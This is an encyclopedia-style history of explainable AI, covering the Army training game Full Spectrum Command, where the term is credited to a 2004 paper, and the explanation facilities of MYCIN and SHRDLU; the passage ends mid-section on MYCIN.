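# Explainable artificial intelligence: the origin of the term and the early systems that explained their own behaviour

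## What it means for a program to explain its own behaviour

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI systems explain what they do in terms people can follow. In 2004 the term referred to a feature of a US Army training game that let computer-controlled soldiers answer questions about what their platoon was doing. Since about 2016 it has mostly meant methods for making machine-learned models understandable. Programs that explain themselves are older than either meaning. By 1973, MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, could explain itself in a crude way. The people who built the early systems disagreed about what an explanation is, and a small invented example shows most of the disagreement.

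### A squad waits outside a building

An officer training in a combat simulation orders a platoon to clear a building. The program that controls the platoon splits her order between two squads. A security squad must close off the building on all sides before an assault squad goes in. The assault squad stands idle against a wall for several minutes. After the mission, the officer plays back the recording, stops it at that point, clicks on one of the soldiers and asks why he is waiting.

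The program could answer from what it stored while it ran: "The assault squad's task is to enter the building. That task is waiting. The security squad's task, closing off the building, is still under way." This answer is accurate and easy to produce, and it is enough if the officer had lost track of who was doing what. If she wanted to know why the assault had to wait for the other squad, it does not give her the reason.

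Soldiers secure the perimeter of a building before entering it because people inside could otherwise slip away or let others in, and the soldiers who enter could be attacked from behind. A program can carry out the two tasks in the right order every time without containing this reason. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) admitted that the system in their training game could not tell a user why the perimeter had to come first, because its task knowledge included the order of the steps but no reason for it.

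Another way to answer is to rerun the program in the same situation, changing one fact at a time. Suppose the assault squad waited when it was dark, it had lost two men, somebody had moved behind a window, and the north exit was open. The squad still waits if it is daylight, if the two men are restored, or if nobody moves behind the window, but it goes in if the north exit is closed. It therefore waited because the north exit was open, and the other three facts made no difference. A list of everything the program had stored at that moment would have included all four facts without showing which one mattered.

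A good answer to "why?" also depends on who is asking. The officer may want to know whether her own plan caused the delay, in which case a good answer is that she sent the security squad the long way round. An instructor would rather discuss the tactic, while a programmer looking for a bug wants the exact condition that failed and when it failed. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the book in which MYCIN's developers looked back on the project, reports that some simple questions from doctors could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information was available about the patient and what had already been discussed. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which an unusual treatment recommendation calls for an account of biological mechanisms if a physician asks,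 more basic information about the condition if the patient asks, and perhaps something about possible bias if a hospital administrator asks.

So far the answers are consistent, but they diverge when something goes wrong. If the security squad had closed every exit in time but a bug had lost the message marking its task complete, the stored data would still show the task under way, and an answer drawn from them would repeat the error. The tactical reasoning would still be sound, but it would no longer justify the assault squad's waiting, since the exits were covered. Rerunning the decision would still identify the entry that made the squad wait, but would not reveal that the entry was false. The officer would need to know that her plan had worked, while the programmer would need to know which message went missing.

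### The terms

The program that controls the squad is an *agent*, a program that acts over time in a world, here a simulated one. Much of the early work on explanation dealt instead with *expert systems*, which give specialist advice by applying knowledge that people have written down. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the same book, requires an expert system to be understandable and to take in new knowledge easily, as well as to give good advice.

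Usually the knowledge takes the form of *production rules*, if-then statements that the program applies when their conditions hold. Two such rules would be enough to run the assault squad:

- If a squad's task is to enter a building, and the building is closed off, then the squad enters.
- If soldiers cover every exit, then the building is closed off.

A program can chain these rules forwards, from the facts about the exits to the decision to enter. It can also start from the decision and work back to the facts it needs to check. MYCIN mostly worked backwards, which is convenient for explanation because everything the program looks up then has a purpose that it can display. In this example, the program checks the north exit to find out whether the building is closed off, which it needs to establish to decide whether to enter.

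A program's *record* is whatever it stores about its own run. An agent might record the tasks it assigned and the events it noticed; an expert system might record the goals it pursued and the rules it tried. Someone has to decide beforehand what to record, and could easily leave out something an explanation needs. The waiting squad, for example, stands still because a rule did *not* apply, so a record of only the rules that succeeded would not explain the wait. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN avoided this problem by keeping, for each goal, the rules it had tried, whether each one succeeded and, where one failed, why. Agents have a further difficulty. A doctor could question MYCIN during a consultation, but the officer asks about the wall after the battle is over, so the agent must have stored the situation or be able to rebuild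 it.

A *justification* explains why a step is sensible, rather than reporting that the program took it. In the case above, the remark about unwatched exits is a justification. Swartout drew this distinction in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, pointing out that the knowledge behind a justification is needed only while someone is writing the program and does not appear in the code. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, locates the missing step "unrecorded, in the system builder's mind". This makes it slightly odd to call the tactical reason the soldier's reason, because it was someone's reason for putting the two tasks in that order and played no part in the computation that kept the squad at the wall.

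An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the behaviour. Faithful explanations are usually contrasted with merely plausible ones, which *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) defines as those that sound reasonable to people, whether or not they reflect how the system reached its decision. In the earlier example of the lost message, "We held back because our losses had left us too weak" is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would be "We held back because the entry for the perimeter task read *incomplete*", even though a human soldier would not put it that way.

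A *post-hoc explanation* is one that a separate process constructs after the behaviour. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece, 2018), for example, contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency and reserves the term for accounts of an output that make no reference to the system's inner workings. On either usage, a post-hoc explanation is not necessarily made up. The experiment with the north exit took place after the event and found the right fact because it ran the squad's own decision procedure again. A text generator given only the fact that the squad waited, and asked for a reason, would probably also mention exits. Its answer might be right, but it would not be based on what happened inside the program.

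### Written rules and learned numbers

People wrote the rules in all the systems described above. A neural network instead has numbers, often a great many, which a training procedure adjusts bit by bit until the network's outputs score well. A network controlling the assault squad would take in figures for positions, light, losses and messages, multiply and add them through many layers, and produce a score for each possible action, with "wait" scoring highest. Nobody would have written a rule about exits. An engineer could record every calculation, but the record would hardly help. Preece observes that a person may or may not learn something from a trace of rules, but is unlikely to learn anything from the weights of a many-layered network. Such a system is called an *opaque model*, meaning that nobody can read its reasons from its stored numbers. *Interpretability* is the research that tries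 to understand such systems, often by examining their internal workings. Justifying the network's behaviour is also difficult, because no programmer chose the order of the steps or had a reason for it. Changing one fact at a time works better, because it requires only that someone can alter the inputs and watch the output. Systems with written rules can be hard to understand too. MYCIN's explanations did not cover the parts of it that were ordinary program code, and long chains of rules are hard to follow even when each rule is in plain English.

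### From MYCIN to language models

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations in 1973 consisted of one command, which displayed in English the rule behind the question the program had just asked. The facility grew over the next few years. *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (Neches, Swartout and Moore, 1985) then proposed building expert systems so that the knowledge and reasoning behind their design are preserved. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) extended the work from advisory programs to agents. It presented Debrief, which explained a simulated fighter pilot's decisions by replaying them under altered conditions. The developers of an Army training game delivered the final software in February 2003, and van Lent and colleagues published a paper on it in 2004. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core,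 Lane and colleagues, 2006) credits that paper with coining "explainable artificial intelligence", though van Lent was an author of both papers.

The phrase became widely known through DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA launched a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence in 2016, according to TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), and aimed it at neural networks. Today a user can ask a language model, a neural network trained on text, why it gave an answer and get a fluent explanation. Some of these self-explanations pass a fairly demanding test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own prediction, and found that the edits worked more often for larger models. This test resembles the north-exit experiment, except that the model itself has to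 pick out the fact that matters.

### Where the designers part company

Whether someone can add explanation to a finished agent depends on which kind of answer the officer should get. Another team can later add reports of what the program did, if it stored enough data, or results of experiments, if it can be rerun from a past situation. To give her the tactical reason, someone must have recorded it when the program was written, or must add it afterwards and update it whenever the soldiers' behaviour changes.

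It is also unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation of the DARPA programme by its manager (Gunning, 2017), lists what users want to ask a learned model: why it did that, why it did not do something else, and when they can trust it. The officer could ask her soldier all of these questions, but the same kind of answer may not exist for a neural network.

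Language models raise a problem that MYCIN's builders did not face, because they will produce any of the four answers on request. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model generates its explanation in a further computation, which starts from the answer already given and may not involve whatever caused that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more strongly that the models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), by contrast, presents evidence that a model trained to describe its own behaviour can describe it better than the training target it learned from. It therefore remains an open question whether a network can report on itself or only writes what a reasonable soldier would have said.

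MYCIN's developers listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two differ from the others because an explanation can win acceptance or persuade people even when it misinforms them. An officer who is told that the squad held back because of its losses may be satisfied and trust the program more, even though that is not why the squad waited.

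## Full Spectrum Command, the training game behind the term

The example of the waiting squad comes from Full Spectrum Command, a game the US Army used to train captains to lead a company of light infantry. The Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT), an Army-funded laboratory at the University of Southern California, developed it with Quicksilver Software, a commercial game developer. A press article, *New Army Soldiers Game Gamers* (2001), describes what appears to be the same project under the name CS XII, a PC title in which the player leads a company of about 100. In the version van Lent and colleagues describe, the user commands about 120 soldiers in three to five platoons. The explanation feature was a small part of the game and is hard to understand without knowing the rest of it.

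### Commanding a company from the ground

Missions take place in a virtual copy of the McKenna site at Fort Benning, Georgia, where infantry commanders run live urban combat exercises. The copy can hold up to 80 civilians and opposing insurgents, who wear no uniform. A mission has three phases.

In the planning phase, the user reads the order that sets the mission, organises the company and fills in an "execution matrix", a grid with a row for each platoon and a column for each stage of the plan. Each cell holds one task, such as clearing a building, moving to a checkpoint or giving supporting fire. The platoons start the next column's tasks at a preset time or when a code word comes over the radio.

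The plan then runs, and the user can change it by sending short new orders. The user sees the battle through the eyes of the company commander, rather than from above as in most strategy games. The commander is sometimes far from the fighting, and the mission fails if the commander dies. StrategyPage (2003) reported the game's release in February of that year and highlighted the restricted view, noting that earlier wargames for company commanders had presented a map, while this one showed only what the commander could see and hear. A user could therefore finish a mission without having seen much of it.

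The third phase is the after-action review, the military practice of going back over an exercise to establish what happened, why, and how to do better. The user goes through it with an instructor. They can look at casualty figures, the original plan and the opponent's plan, and replay the mission with a camera that moves freely over the whole site. The explanation feature is part of this replay.

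### How an order reached a soldier

Two programs shared control of the soldiers. The Control AI handled individuals and the smallest teams, finding them paths and cover and making them return fire. It ran inside the game's main loop, which had to repeat at least 30 times a second, so each decision had to take a short, predictable time of only a few milliseconds. The Command AI, which handled platoons and squads, ran separately and could take longer to choose tasks and divide up units.

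Each task in the Command AI had conditions for starting, conditions for success and conditions for giving up, along with a list of possible sub-tasks and a piece of C++ code that carried it out. (Van Lent and colleagues give the size of this hierarchy as "N total tasks in M levels", and never fill in the numbers.)

Suppose the user's matrix tells 2nd platoon to clear a building. When that stage of the plan begins and the starting conditions hold, the Command AI runs the code for the task, which assigns one squad to secure the perimeter and groups the others into a unit to assault the building. The assault then splits into one task for each floor, and squads take the floors one at a time in a fixed order. Each floor splits into rooms, and each room goes to a fire team of four soldiers, with movement orders that send every soldier to one of several "positions of dominance" inside it. A team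 that has finished its room can take another on the same floor. Meanwhile, the Control AI works out each soldier's path and can make him take cover or shoot back whatever his place in the plan.

The captain gave one order, and the soldier she is watching is four steps removed from it. If he crouches behind a car, she cannot easily tell whether he is there because of her plan, the way the Command AI divided the platoon, or a shot from a window. Van Lent and colleagues feared that users might feel their orders made no real difference to what the soldiers did, or might blame the AI for a failure that their own orders had caused. Wrongly blaming the AI is especially bad in a training tool, because a student who blames the software for a lost battle has no reason to look at the plan again.

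MYCIN's developers had a slightly different reason for wanting explanations, which was to persuade doctors that the program's advice was sound. A captain in Full Spectrum Command gave the instructions and needed to see how the program had followed them. Ideally, van Lent and colleagues thought, she could start from an order she had given and follow without difficulty how the AI had applied what it knew and arrived at what the soldiers did on the screen.

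### From the log to an answer

While a mission ran, the game wrote a time-stamped log of what the soldiers' AI was doing. It contained five kinds of record:

- *Weapon Fire*, when one character shot at another: the weapon, the range, details of shooter and target, the chance of a hit, whether the shot hit, and its effect.
- *Unit Generation*, when the user or the AI created a unit, for example by splitting a platoon into squads: the unit's parent, formation, purpose, leader, number of soldiers, task and status, and whether it was in position or on the move.
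- *Unit Update*, when any of the changeable details of a unit changed.
- *Task Generation*, when a unit received a new task: the task, the unit, the task's status and the larger task it came from.
- *Task Update*, when a task's status changed, for example when a squad finished securing a perimeter.

A mission lasted between half an hour and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of these records. At the start of the review, the explanation system read all of them once. It calculated the mission's length, casualties and ammunition use, and marked nine kinds of key event on a timeline. Six covered the death or wounding of a friendly soldier, an enemy soldier or a civilian. The other three were a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy, and the start and the completion of a platoon's task. Blue marks concerned the user's side, red marks the enemy and white marks civilians.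 The user could click a mark to jump to that time and place, and a tight cluster of marks often meant a part of the battle worth watching.

Simple, imperfect rules picked out these events. "First contact" meant the first time a soldier in the unit fired on the enemy, so the rule missed cases where a platoon came under fire and never shot back.

The third job was answering questions. As the replay moved forward, the system stepped through the log and tracked the current state of every unit and task. The user could stop the replay at any moment, click on a friendly soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about his platoon.

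| Question | What the answer contained |
|---|---|
| What is the platoon's mission? | The platoon's main task and the steps directly below it |
| What is the platoon's mission status? | Whether the main task and each of those steps was active, complete or waiting |
| How is the platoon task organized? | The units the platoon had split into, and the number of soldiers in each |
| How many soldiers are in the platoon? | The total, and how many of them were dead or wounded |
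| What is the platoon's ammo status? | For each type of weapon: green (less than 75% used), red (more than 75% used) or black (none left) |

When 2nd platoon splits into a security squad and an assault unit, the system adds two Unit Generation records and two Task Generation records to the log. Both new tasks are recorded with the number of the clear-building task as their parent. If the user stops the replay a minute later and asks for the mission status, the system can find the main task, its two sub-tasks, the units responsible and how far each has got. It then fills in templates, which are English sentences with gaps for the names and the status, to report that "1st squad's secure building perimeter task is active" and that the assault is waiting. Once the log contains a Task Update for the finished perimeter, the system gives a different answer to the same question.

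The system does not interpret language in this process. The designers used a fixed menu so that the system could answer whatever the user asked, but this also meant that they chose the possible questions in advance. After the game's release, the ICT team drew up a much longer list. In *Explaining Intelligent Behavior in Military Simulations for Analysis and Tutoring*, Van Lent, Core and colleagues refer to over a hundred general types of question, which they had collected from recordings of after-action reviews, from military experts and from work with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They call the version of the explanation system in Full Spectrum Command a proof of concept.

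### What the answers left out

None of the five questions begins with "why". A user who asks about the mission learns that the assault is waiting and that the perimeter is not yet secure, but has to infer that the assault is waiting for the perimeter. The clear-building task did contain the rule that the perimeter comes first, but none of the five kinds of record stored which condition a waiting task was waiting for. MYCIN had kept the equivalent fact about its rules in the 1970s. For the Control AI, the log recorded every shot but not a soldier's reason for taking cover or choosing a particular street.

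These gaps would have been fairly easy to fill, since the game computed the missing facts while it ran and could have stored them. The tactical reason for securing the perimeter first was harder to supply, and Van Lent and colleagues regarded its absence as the fundamental limitation of their system. Developers could write the reason into each task by hand, but the team thought this unwieldy because it added a step to creating or changing any task. They preferred to write down the basic principles of infantry tactics and have an automated planner derive the behaviour from them. The system could then answer a "why" question by retracing the derivation, and the explanation would be certain to match the behaviour because both came from the same source. Explainable Expert Systems, a project at another University of Southern California institute, had already tried a similar approach with advisory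 programs.

The drawback of the second remedy is that it replaces the AI it is meant to explain. Quicksilver had already written the soldiers' AI under commercial deadlines, and the team found its behaviour hard to change when it began a new version for the Singapore Armed Forces, who funded that version and had a different doctrine. A second paper about the game, *A Tactical and Strategic AI Interface for Real-Time Strategy Games*, by van Lent, Carpenter and colleagues, calls the soldiers' AI "ad-hoc" and describes work on interfaces that would let researchers plug in other systems, including planners. That work was still unfinished, and its purpose was to compare AI systems, not to improve explanation.

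The missing reason may not have mattered much in a classroom, because an instructor took part in the review and any infantry instructor can explain why soldiers secure a perimeter. It would matter more to a captain who played alone, as some did in their free time.

Early versions of the system also answered questions about squads and fire teams, but the team later removed these answers for two reasons. First, a company commander should concentrate on platoons, which are his immediate subordinates. Second, the explanations "uncovered aspects" of the soldiers' behaviour that did not match Army doctrine, which nobody could see by watching the soldiers move. These mismatches arose because military experts could not agree on how to interpret the doctrine and because the schedule was tight.

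The explanations were accurate and revealed a fault that observation alone had missed. The team responded by removing the explanations, and the behaviour seems to have stayed the same. There was some reason to do this, since captains were supposed to learn doctrine from the game, and a soldier who described an incorrect drill might teach it to them. Where the experts disagreed, it is not clear what the correct behaviour would have been. But the system no longer explained the decisions that would have benefited most from inspection.

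Two years later Core and colleagues, including van Lent, argued for the opposite policy, that explanations should expose departures from doctrine. They point out that the military also uses simulations to make predictions, so it has to check that the simulated soldiers follow doctrine. They imagine a rifleman whose program never checks the rules of engagement before firing. An observer who can only watch has to keep running the simulation until the rifleman fires when the rules forbid it, while one who can question the rifleman can ask after a single shot whether the rules played any part in it.

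### What the Army measured

Fort Benning began using trial versions of the game in the summer of 2002, in the course that prepares infantry captains for company command. Captains used them in classroom exercises on building an execution matrix and coordinating units in battle. US soldiers also took the game to Afghanistan, where they were training captains for the new Afghan National Army. The 2004 paper reported that about 20% of the instructors on the Fort Benning course used the game, and predicted that more would do so as the school acquired suitable graphics cards and trained more instructors.

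The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. According to van Lent and colleagues, 88% of the soldiers rated its fidelity, or closeness to the real thing, as "excellent" or "adequate". The game had high training value according to 60% of them, and little or none according to 18%. The soldiers ranked the behaviour of their own subordinate units as the area where fidelity mattered most, followed by the behaviour of the enemy.

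The paper concludes that soldiers were watching the AI closely and that most found it acceptable. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is weakly supported, because the 88% refers to the game as a whole and combines "excellent" with "adequate" ratings. An officer who considered the buildings and weapons excellent but the soldiers poor could still be counted in the 88%.

*Exploring the Use of a Multiplayer Game to Train Infantry Company Commanders* (Beal, 2009), a later account from the same Army institute, is less favourable. It describes training games that captains at Fort Benning had used, in which each student commanded a company of computer-generated soldiers. These soldiers often behaved in predetermined ways that made the missions less believable, and the students could not exercise realistic command over them. Beal also reports that soldiers' opinion of a game's value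 depended on direct guidance from qualified instructors, and not necessarily on the game. He is writing about infantry training games in general, so his criticism cannot be assumed to apply to Full Spectrum Command, although the description fits it. The course later tried a game in which people played nearly all the soldiers. This also gave captains another way to get explanations, since they could ask their human subordinates what they were thinking.

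The 2003 evaluation did not test the explanations. Van Lent and colleagues say so and name a separate evaluation as their immediate next step. In 2006 Core and colleagues, by then working on a successor, were still planning an evaluation with the same Army institute. The first system called "explainable AI" therefore entered service without evidence that its explanations helped anyone understand a mission.

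### Who coined the term

Core and colleagues, who include van Lent, credit the 2004 paper with coining the term, so van Lent is crediting his own earlier work. He was in a good position to know whether his team had taken the phrase from somebody else, but his word is not independent confirmation. The 2004 paper does not claim to have coined the term. It uses the full phrase in its title and mentions "an Explainable AI (XAI) feature" in its first paragraph without further comment.

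Other evidence points the same way, but it is weaker than it looks. Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, gives the 2004 paper as the earliest citation for XAI, and its next examples date from 2016 and 2017. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also credits the paper with the first use of the abbreviation, but relies on another survey for that claim. Online searches find no earlier use of the full phrase, but they do not cover every book, technical report and set of conference slides from before 2004, and someone else could easily have thought of such a simple phrase. The team may also have been using the name for some time, because trial versions of the game had reached classrooms two years before the paper appeared. The safest claim is that the 2004 paper contains the earliest known use in print.

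The adjective is older than the 2004 paper. Neches and colleagues used "explainable" in the title of a 1985 paper on expert systems, so the new step in 2004 was to apply it to "artificial intelligence" instead. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) states that the 2004 paper introduced the term "explainability", which seems inconsistent with the 1985 title unless the claim is only about the noun. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (2024) overlooks the 2004 paper and says that the name was first used twelve years later, in 2016, when DARPA promoted its programme. The mistake is understandable, because the programme made the phrase famous and hardly anyone working on neural networks had reason to read about an infantry game.

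The meaning of the phrase has also changed. Game developers use "AI" for the code that controls characters, and the 2004 paper follows this usage in naming its components. The NPC AI (for "non-player character") controls the soldiers and consists of the Control AI and the Command AI. A separate component, the Explainable AI, provides the explanations. Today one would describe the NPC AI as the AI in need of explanation. The phrase reads like a label for a software module that happened to suit a whole field, although the paper also uses it more generally for AI systems that developers have extended so that they can explain their behaviour.

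According to Core and colleagues, the term in 2004 covered summarising the events of the game, flagging the key ones and explaining the behaviour of computer-controlled characters. Few people today would count the first two as explainable AI. The whole research project at ICT was later called "Explainable AI". The meaning has since moved so far that the Word Spy dictionary defines XAI as a form of AI based on machine learning, though its supporting quotation is about a system whose tasks programmers had written by hand.

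### Two institutes in Marina del Rey

Much of the work that led to the 2004 paper took place in Marina del Rey, a harbour district of Los Angeles where the University of Southern California had two research institutes, ICT and the older Information Sciences Institute (ISI). In an interview, USC Viterbi's *What triggered the need to establish the Information Sciences Institute?*, one of ISI's founders recalls that the university wanted the institute on campus and that he refused because space on any campus is so scarce.

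William Swartout worked at both, and describes his career in an autobiographical essay in *50 Years in Artificial Intelligence* (Swartout, 2024). He joined ISI after finishing his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1981, and worked there on Explainable Expert Systems with Neches, Paris, Moore and others. From 1989 he ran the institute's Intelligent Systems Division. In the 1990s the US defence department noticed that video games were in some ways more engaging than its own simulations, and the Army decided to pay for a university institute that would bring together soldiers, academics and Hollywood. The university signed the contract in August 1999, and Swartout became the new institute's director of technology, responsible for its research projects.

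Lewis Johnson, who built Debrief and published it in 1994, was at ISI from 1985 to 2007, according to The Org's career profile, *Lewis Johnson*. Swartout names him among the Intelligent Systems Division researchers whom ICT borrowed for its first projects, before it had hired enough of its own. Johnson later turned to training games himself, and USC Viterbi's *Tactical Linguist Wins DARPA Distinction* (2005) reports his award for video games that teach soldiers the basics of foreign languages and customs.

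Michael van Lent joined ICT from outside in 2001, according to The Org's *Michael van Lent*, after working at the Naval Research Laboratory and then taking a doctorate at the University of Michigan in 2000. He already knew simulated air combat, the setting of Debrief. DARPA's biography, *Dr Michael van Lent*, says that at the naval laboratory he developed simulated pilots using genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process modelled on natural selection. He also had a link to Soar, the software framework that ran Debrief's pilots, through John Laird, one of its creators. The two published a paper in 2001 on computer games as an application for AI. Another of Soar's creators, Paul Rosenbloom, worked at ISI and coordinated the University of Southern California's proposal for ICT.

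The citations are better evidence of a connection than the nearby addresses. Van Lent and colleagues name MYCIN, Debrief and Explainable Expert Systems as the work that motivated their feature, and say that Debrief influenced the idea of logging an agent's behaviour and searching the log afterwards. Swartout's own part is harder to establish. The 2004 paper cites him but does not thank him, and his essay leaves out Full Spectrum Command, although it describes several of ICT's other simulations at length. The essay has a section headed "Explainable AI at MIT" about the programs he wrote as a graduate student, but the titles of his early papers on them use "explanations" and "explaining" rather than "explainable".

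In 2006, Core and colleagues thanked Swartout for guidance and complained that the designers of explanation systems for simulations had not heeded the lessons of work on expert systems. One of the two systems they meant was Full Spectrum Command, which came from the institute where Swartout directed research.

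## The view that an explanation reports the program's own record

If a program stores its steps in a form people can read, most of an explanation already exists, and the designer only has to find the relevant part and print it in English. Full Spectrum Command's log relied on this idea, which was more than thirty years old by then. Such a report takes little work to produce, and it is accurate as long as the program stored the steps correctly, because nobody has to work out a reason afterwards.

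### SHRDLU and its chain of goals

Terry Winograd built an early example at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His program, SHRDLU, took typed English commands and questions about a simulated robot hand that moved toy blocks and pyramids around a table. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) includes a long dialogue with the program. At one point the user asks for a stack of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. A green pyramid is standing on the smaller red block, so the program first moves the pyramid out of the way.

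Later the user asks when the program picked up that pyramid, and then types "why?". The program answers "to get rid of it". The user asks why four more times, and the program answers that it got rid of the pyramid to clean off the red cube, cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green one, did that to build the stack, and built the stack "because you asked me to".

SHRDLU carried out a command by breaking it into goals. To put one block on another, it had to grasp the first block, which meant clearing its top, which meant getting rid of whatever stood there. When the program completed one of the larger goals, it stored an "event" with a start time, an end time and a reason. The reason was the name of the nearest stored event above it in the tree of goals. For a goal that came straight from the user, the program instead stored a special symbol, which it printed as "because you asked me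 to".

The program therefore answered "why?" by moving one step up the tree, and "how?" by moving one step down, to the goals directly below. A short piece of code for each type of event supplied the verb, such as "to put" after a "why?" or "by putting" after a "how?", and added the names of the objects.

Winograd kept only part of the tree, leaving out individual hand movements. A user who asked how the program had achieved one of its lowest-level goals got the reply "I can't analyze how". The stored reasons gave the goal that each step served, but not why the program chose one alternative over another. For example, when the user allowed either a green cube or a pyramid in the stack, the program picked a green cube that had nothing on top of it, but the stored event had no place for the reason behind that choice.

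Elsewhere in the dialogue, the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid. The program replies that it does not know, because the scene contains no example. The user then tells it to stack up two pyramids, and it tries and fails. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, comments that the system could not examine the details of its own programs, even though they determined what it could do.

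### How a debugging command became WHY and HOW

MYCIN applied the same idea to medical advice. It helped doctors choose drugs for bacterial infections of the blood, often before the laboratory had identified the organism, which took 24 to 48 hours or more. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, say that the program had to explain its results coherently and not be a "black box". This need was perhaps their main reason for building it from rules instead of relying entirely on statistics.

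MYCIN's explanations began almost by accident. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the builders could not recall exactly when they first had the idea. Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command called RULE. When MYCIN asked a question, typing RULE displayed the rule that had prompted it, written in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the group realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify the question to a doctor. They wrote English phrases for the components of the rules, and RULE began to print a translation.

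In 1973 an essay by Gorry persuaded the group that they needed more than RULE, which showed a single rule but not what had led to it. Gorry had worked on an MIT program that advised on kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry argued that experts could improve such a system only if it showed them the facts and steps of its deduction, so that they could correct any that were wrong.

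Randall Davis joined the project and extended the command. He renamed it WHY and made MYCIN keep a record of its goals, so that a doctor could repeat WHY to go up to the main goal of the consultation. He also added HOW, which went down the other branches. Shortliffe wrote a separate facility for typed questions at the end of a session, and Carli Scott expanded it, at first as a master's project. The group published the result in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977).

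The explanation facilities took up little of the program. According to Davis and colleagues, the explanation system occupied about 10K of roughly 130K of memory in 1975, and the facility for typed questions took another 15K. The consultation system that both explained needed 50K.

### From goals to rules

MYCIN started with a goal, such as identifying an organism. It had a stored list of every rule that could conclude anything about the organism's identity, and it tried these rules in turn. If a rule depended on something still unknown, such as the organism's broad category, finding that became a new goal with its own list of rules. When the rules could not settle a goal, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer. For laboratory results, it prompted the doctor first and tried to deduce the result only if the doctor did not have it.

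Davis and colleagues note that MYCIN's handling of goals resembles that of PLANNER, the language Winograd used for SHRDLU's plans, and that SHRDLU could explain itself in some similar ways. In both programs, the reason for a step was the goal one level up. But SHRDLU's goals were things to do, while MYCIN's were mostly things to find out, so a doctor who typed WHY was usually asking why a piece of information mattered.

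Davis's record was the *history tree*. Each point in it stood for a goal and showed whether MYCIN had pursued that goal by asking the doctor, by trying rules, or both. It also listed the rules and whether each had succeeded. If a rule had created a new goal, that goal hung beneath it. In the published example, the top goal is the identity of ORGANISM-1. Below it comes the organism's category, and below that the question of whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Rule 009, which identifies round gram-negative bacteria as *Neisseria*, appears under the top goal as a failure. (Gram-negative refers to the result of a standard staining test. The published diagram says that Rule 009 failed on its first condition, the stain, but this organism was gram-negative and rod-shaped, so it must have failed on the second.)

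The tree contained rules in LISP, which few doctors could read. Translating them into English was fairly easy because the builders had made every rule from about 60 basic functions, each with its own template. For instance, the first condition of Rule 009 is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. The template for SAME has blanks for an object, an attribute and a value, and filling them in produces "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". A new rule made from the standard parts needed no description of its own, as Scott and colleagues point out, so MYCIN could explain it as soon as an expert added it.

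The templates also let one part of the program search the rules that another part was running. To list the rules that could identify *Neisseria*, MYCIN took every rule about identity, used the template to find the blank that held the value, and kept the rules where that value was *Neisseria*.

### The question about hospital infection

Scott and colleagues print part of a session that shows how these pieces worked together. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor responds by typing WHY.

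MYCIN first restates the question as why it is important to know whether the infection began in hospital. It then prints the goal one level up, which is to determine the category of ORGANISM-1, and Rule 037, which connects the question to that goal. It lists the conditions of the rule that it has already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It then gives the condition it has not established, that the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital. If that is also true, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN prints the rule's second, much weaker conclusion last because it is unrelated to the category.

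The doctor types WHY again. MYCIN now interprets the question as why the category matters, and answers that it helps to identify the organism. Rule 003 connects the two. MYCIN has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also matches at least one member of its category in its need for oxygen, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is one of the matching members. In two steps, the doctor has gone from a question about hospitals to the main problem of the consultation.

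The HOW command goes in the other direction. MYCIN numbers every line it prints, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it determined that the organism was facultative. Rule 027 had given evidence of 0.8 for this and 0.2 for the alternative that the organism grows only without oxygen. When the doctor then types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

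The figures in brackets are *certainty factors*, numbers from −1 to 1 that express how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Rule 037 would give its conclusion a support of 0.8 if every condition were certain, but MYCIN had only 0.8 for "facultative". Davis and colleagues explain that the program multiplied the value of the weakest condition by the rule's own factor. If the doctor's answers were all certain, Rule 037 would therefore contribute only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The first WHY displayed 0.8 and described the organism's need for oxygen as "already established", so a doctor had to ask HOW to discover that this was less than certain. Nothing on the screen was false, but a doctor who read only the first answer could be too confident in the conclusion.

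### Steps that MYCIN did not take

Doctors often want to know why something failed to happen. Somebody who suspects a streptococcus will ask why the program ruled it out.

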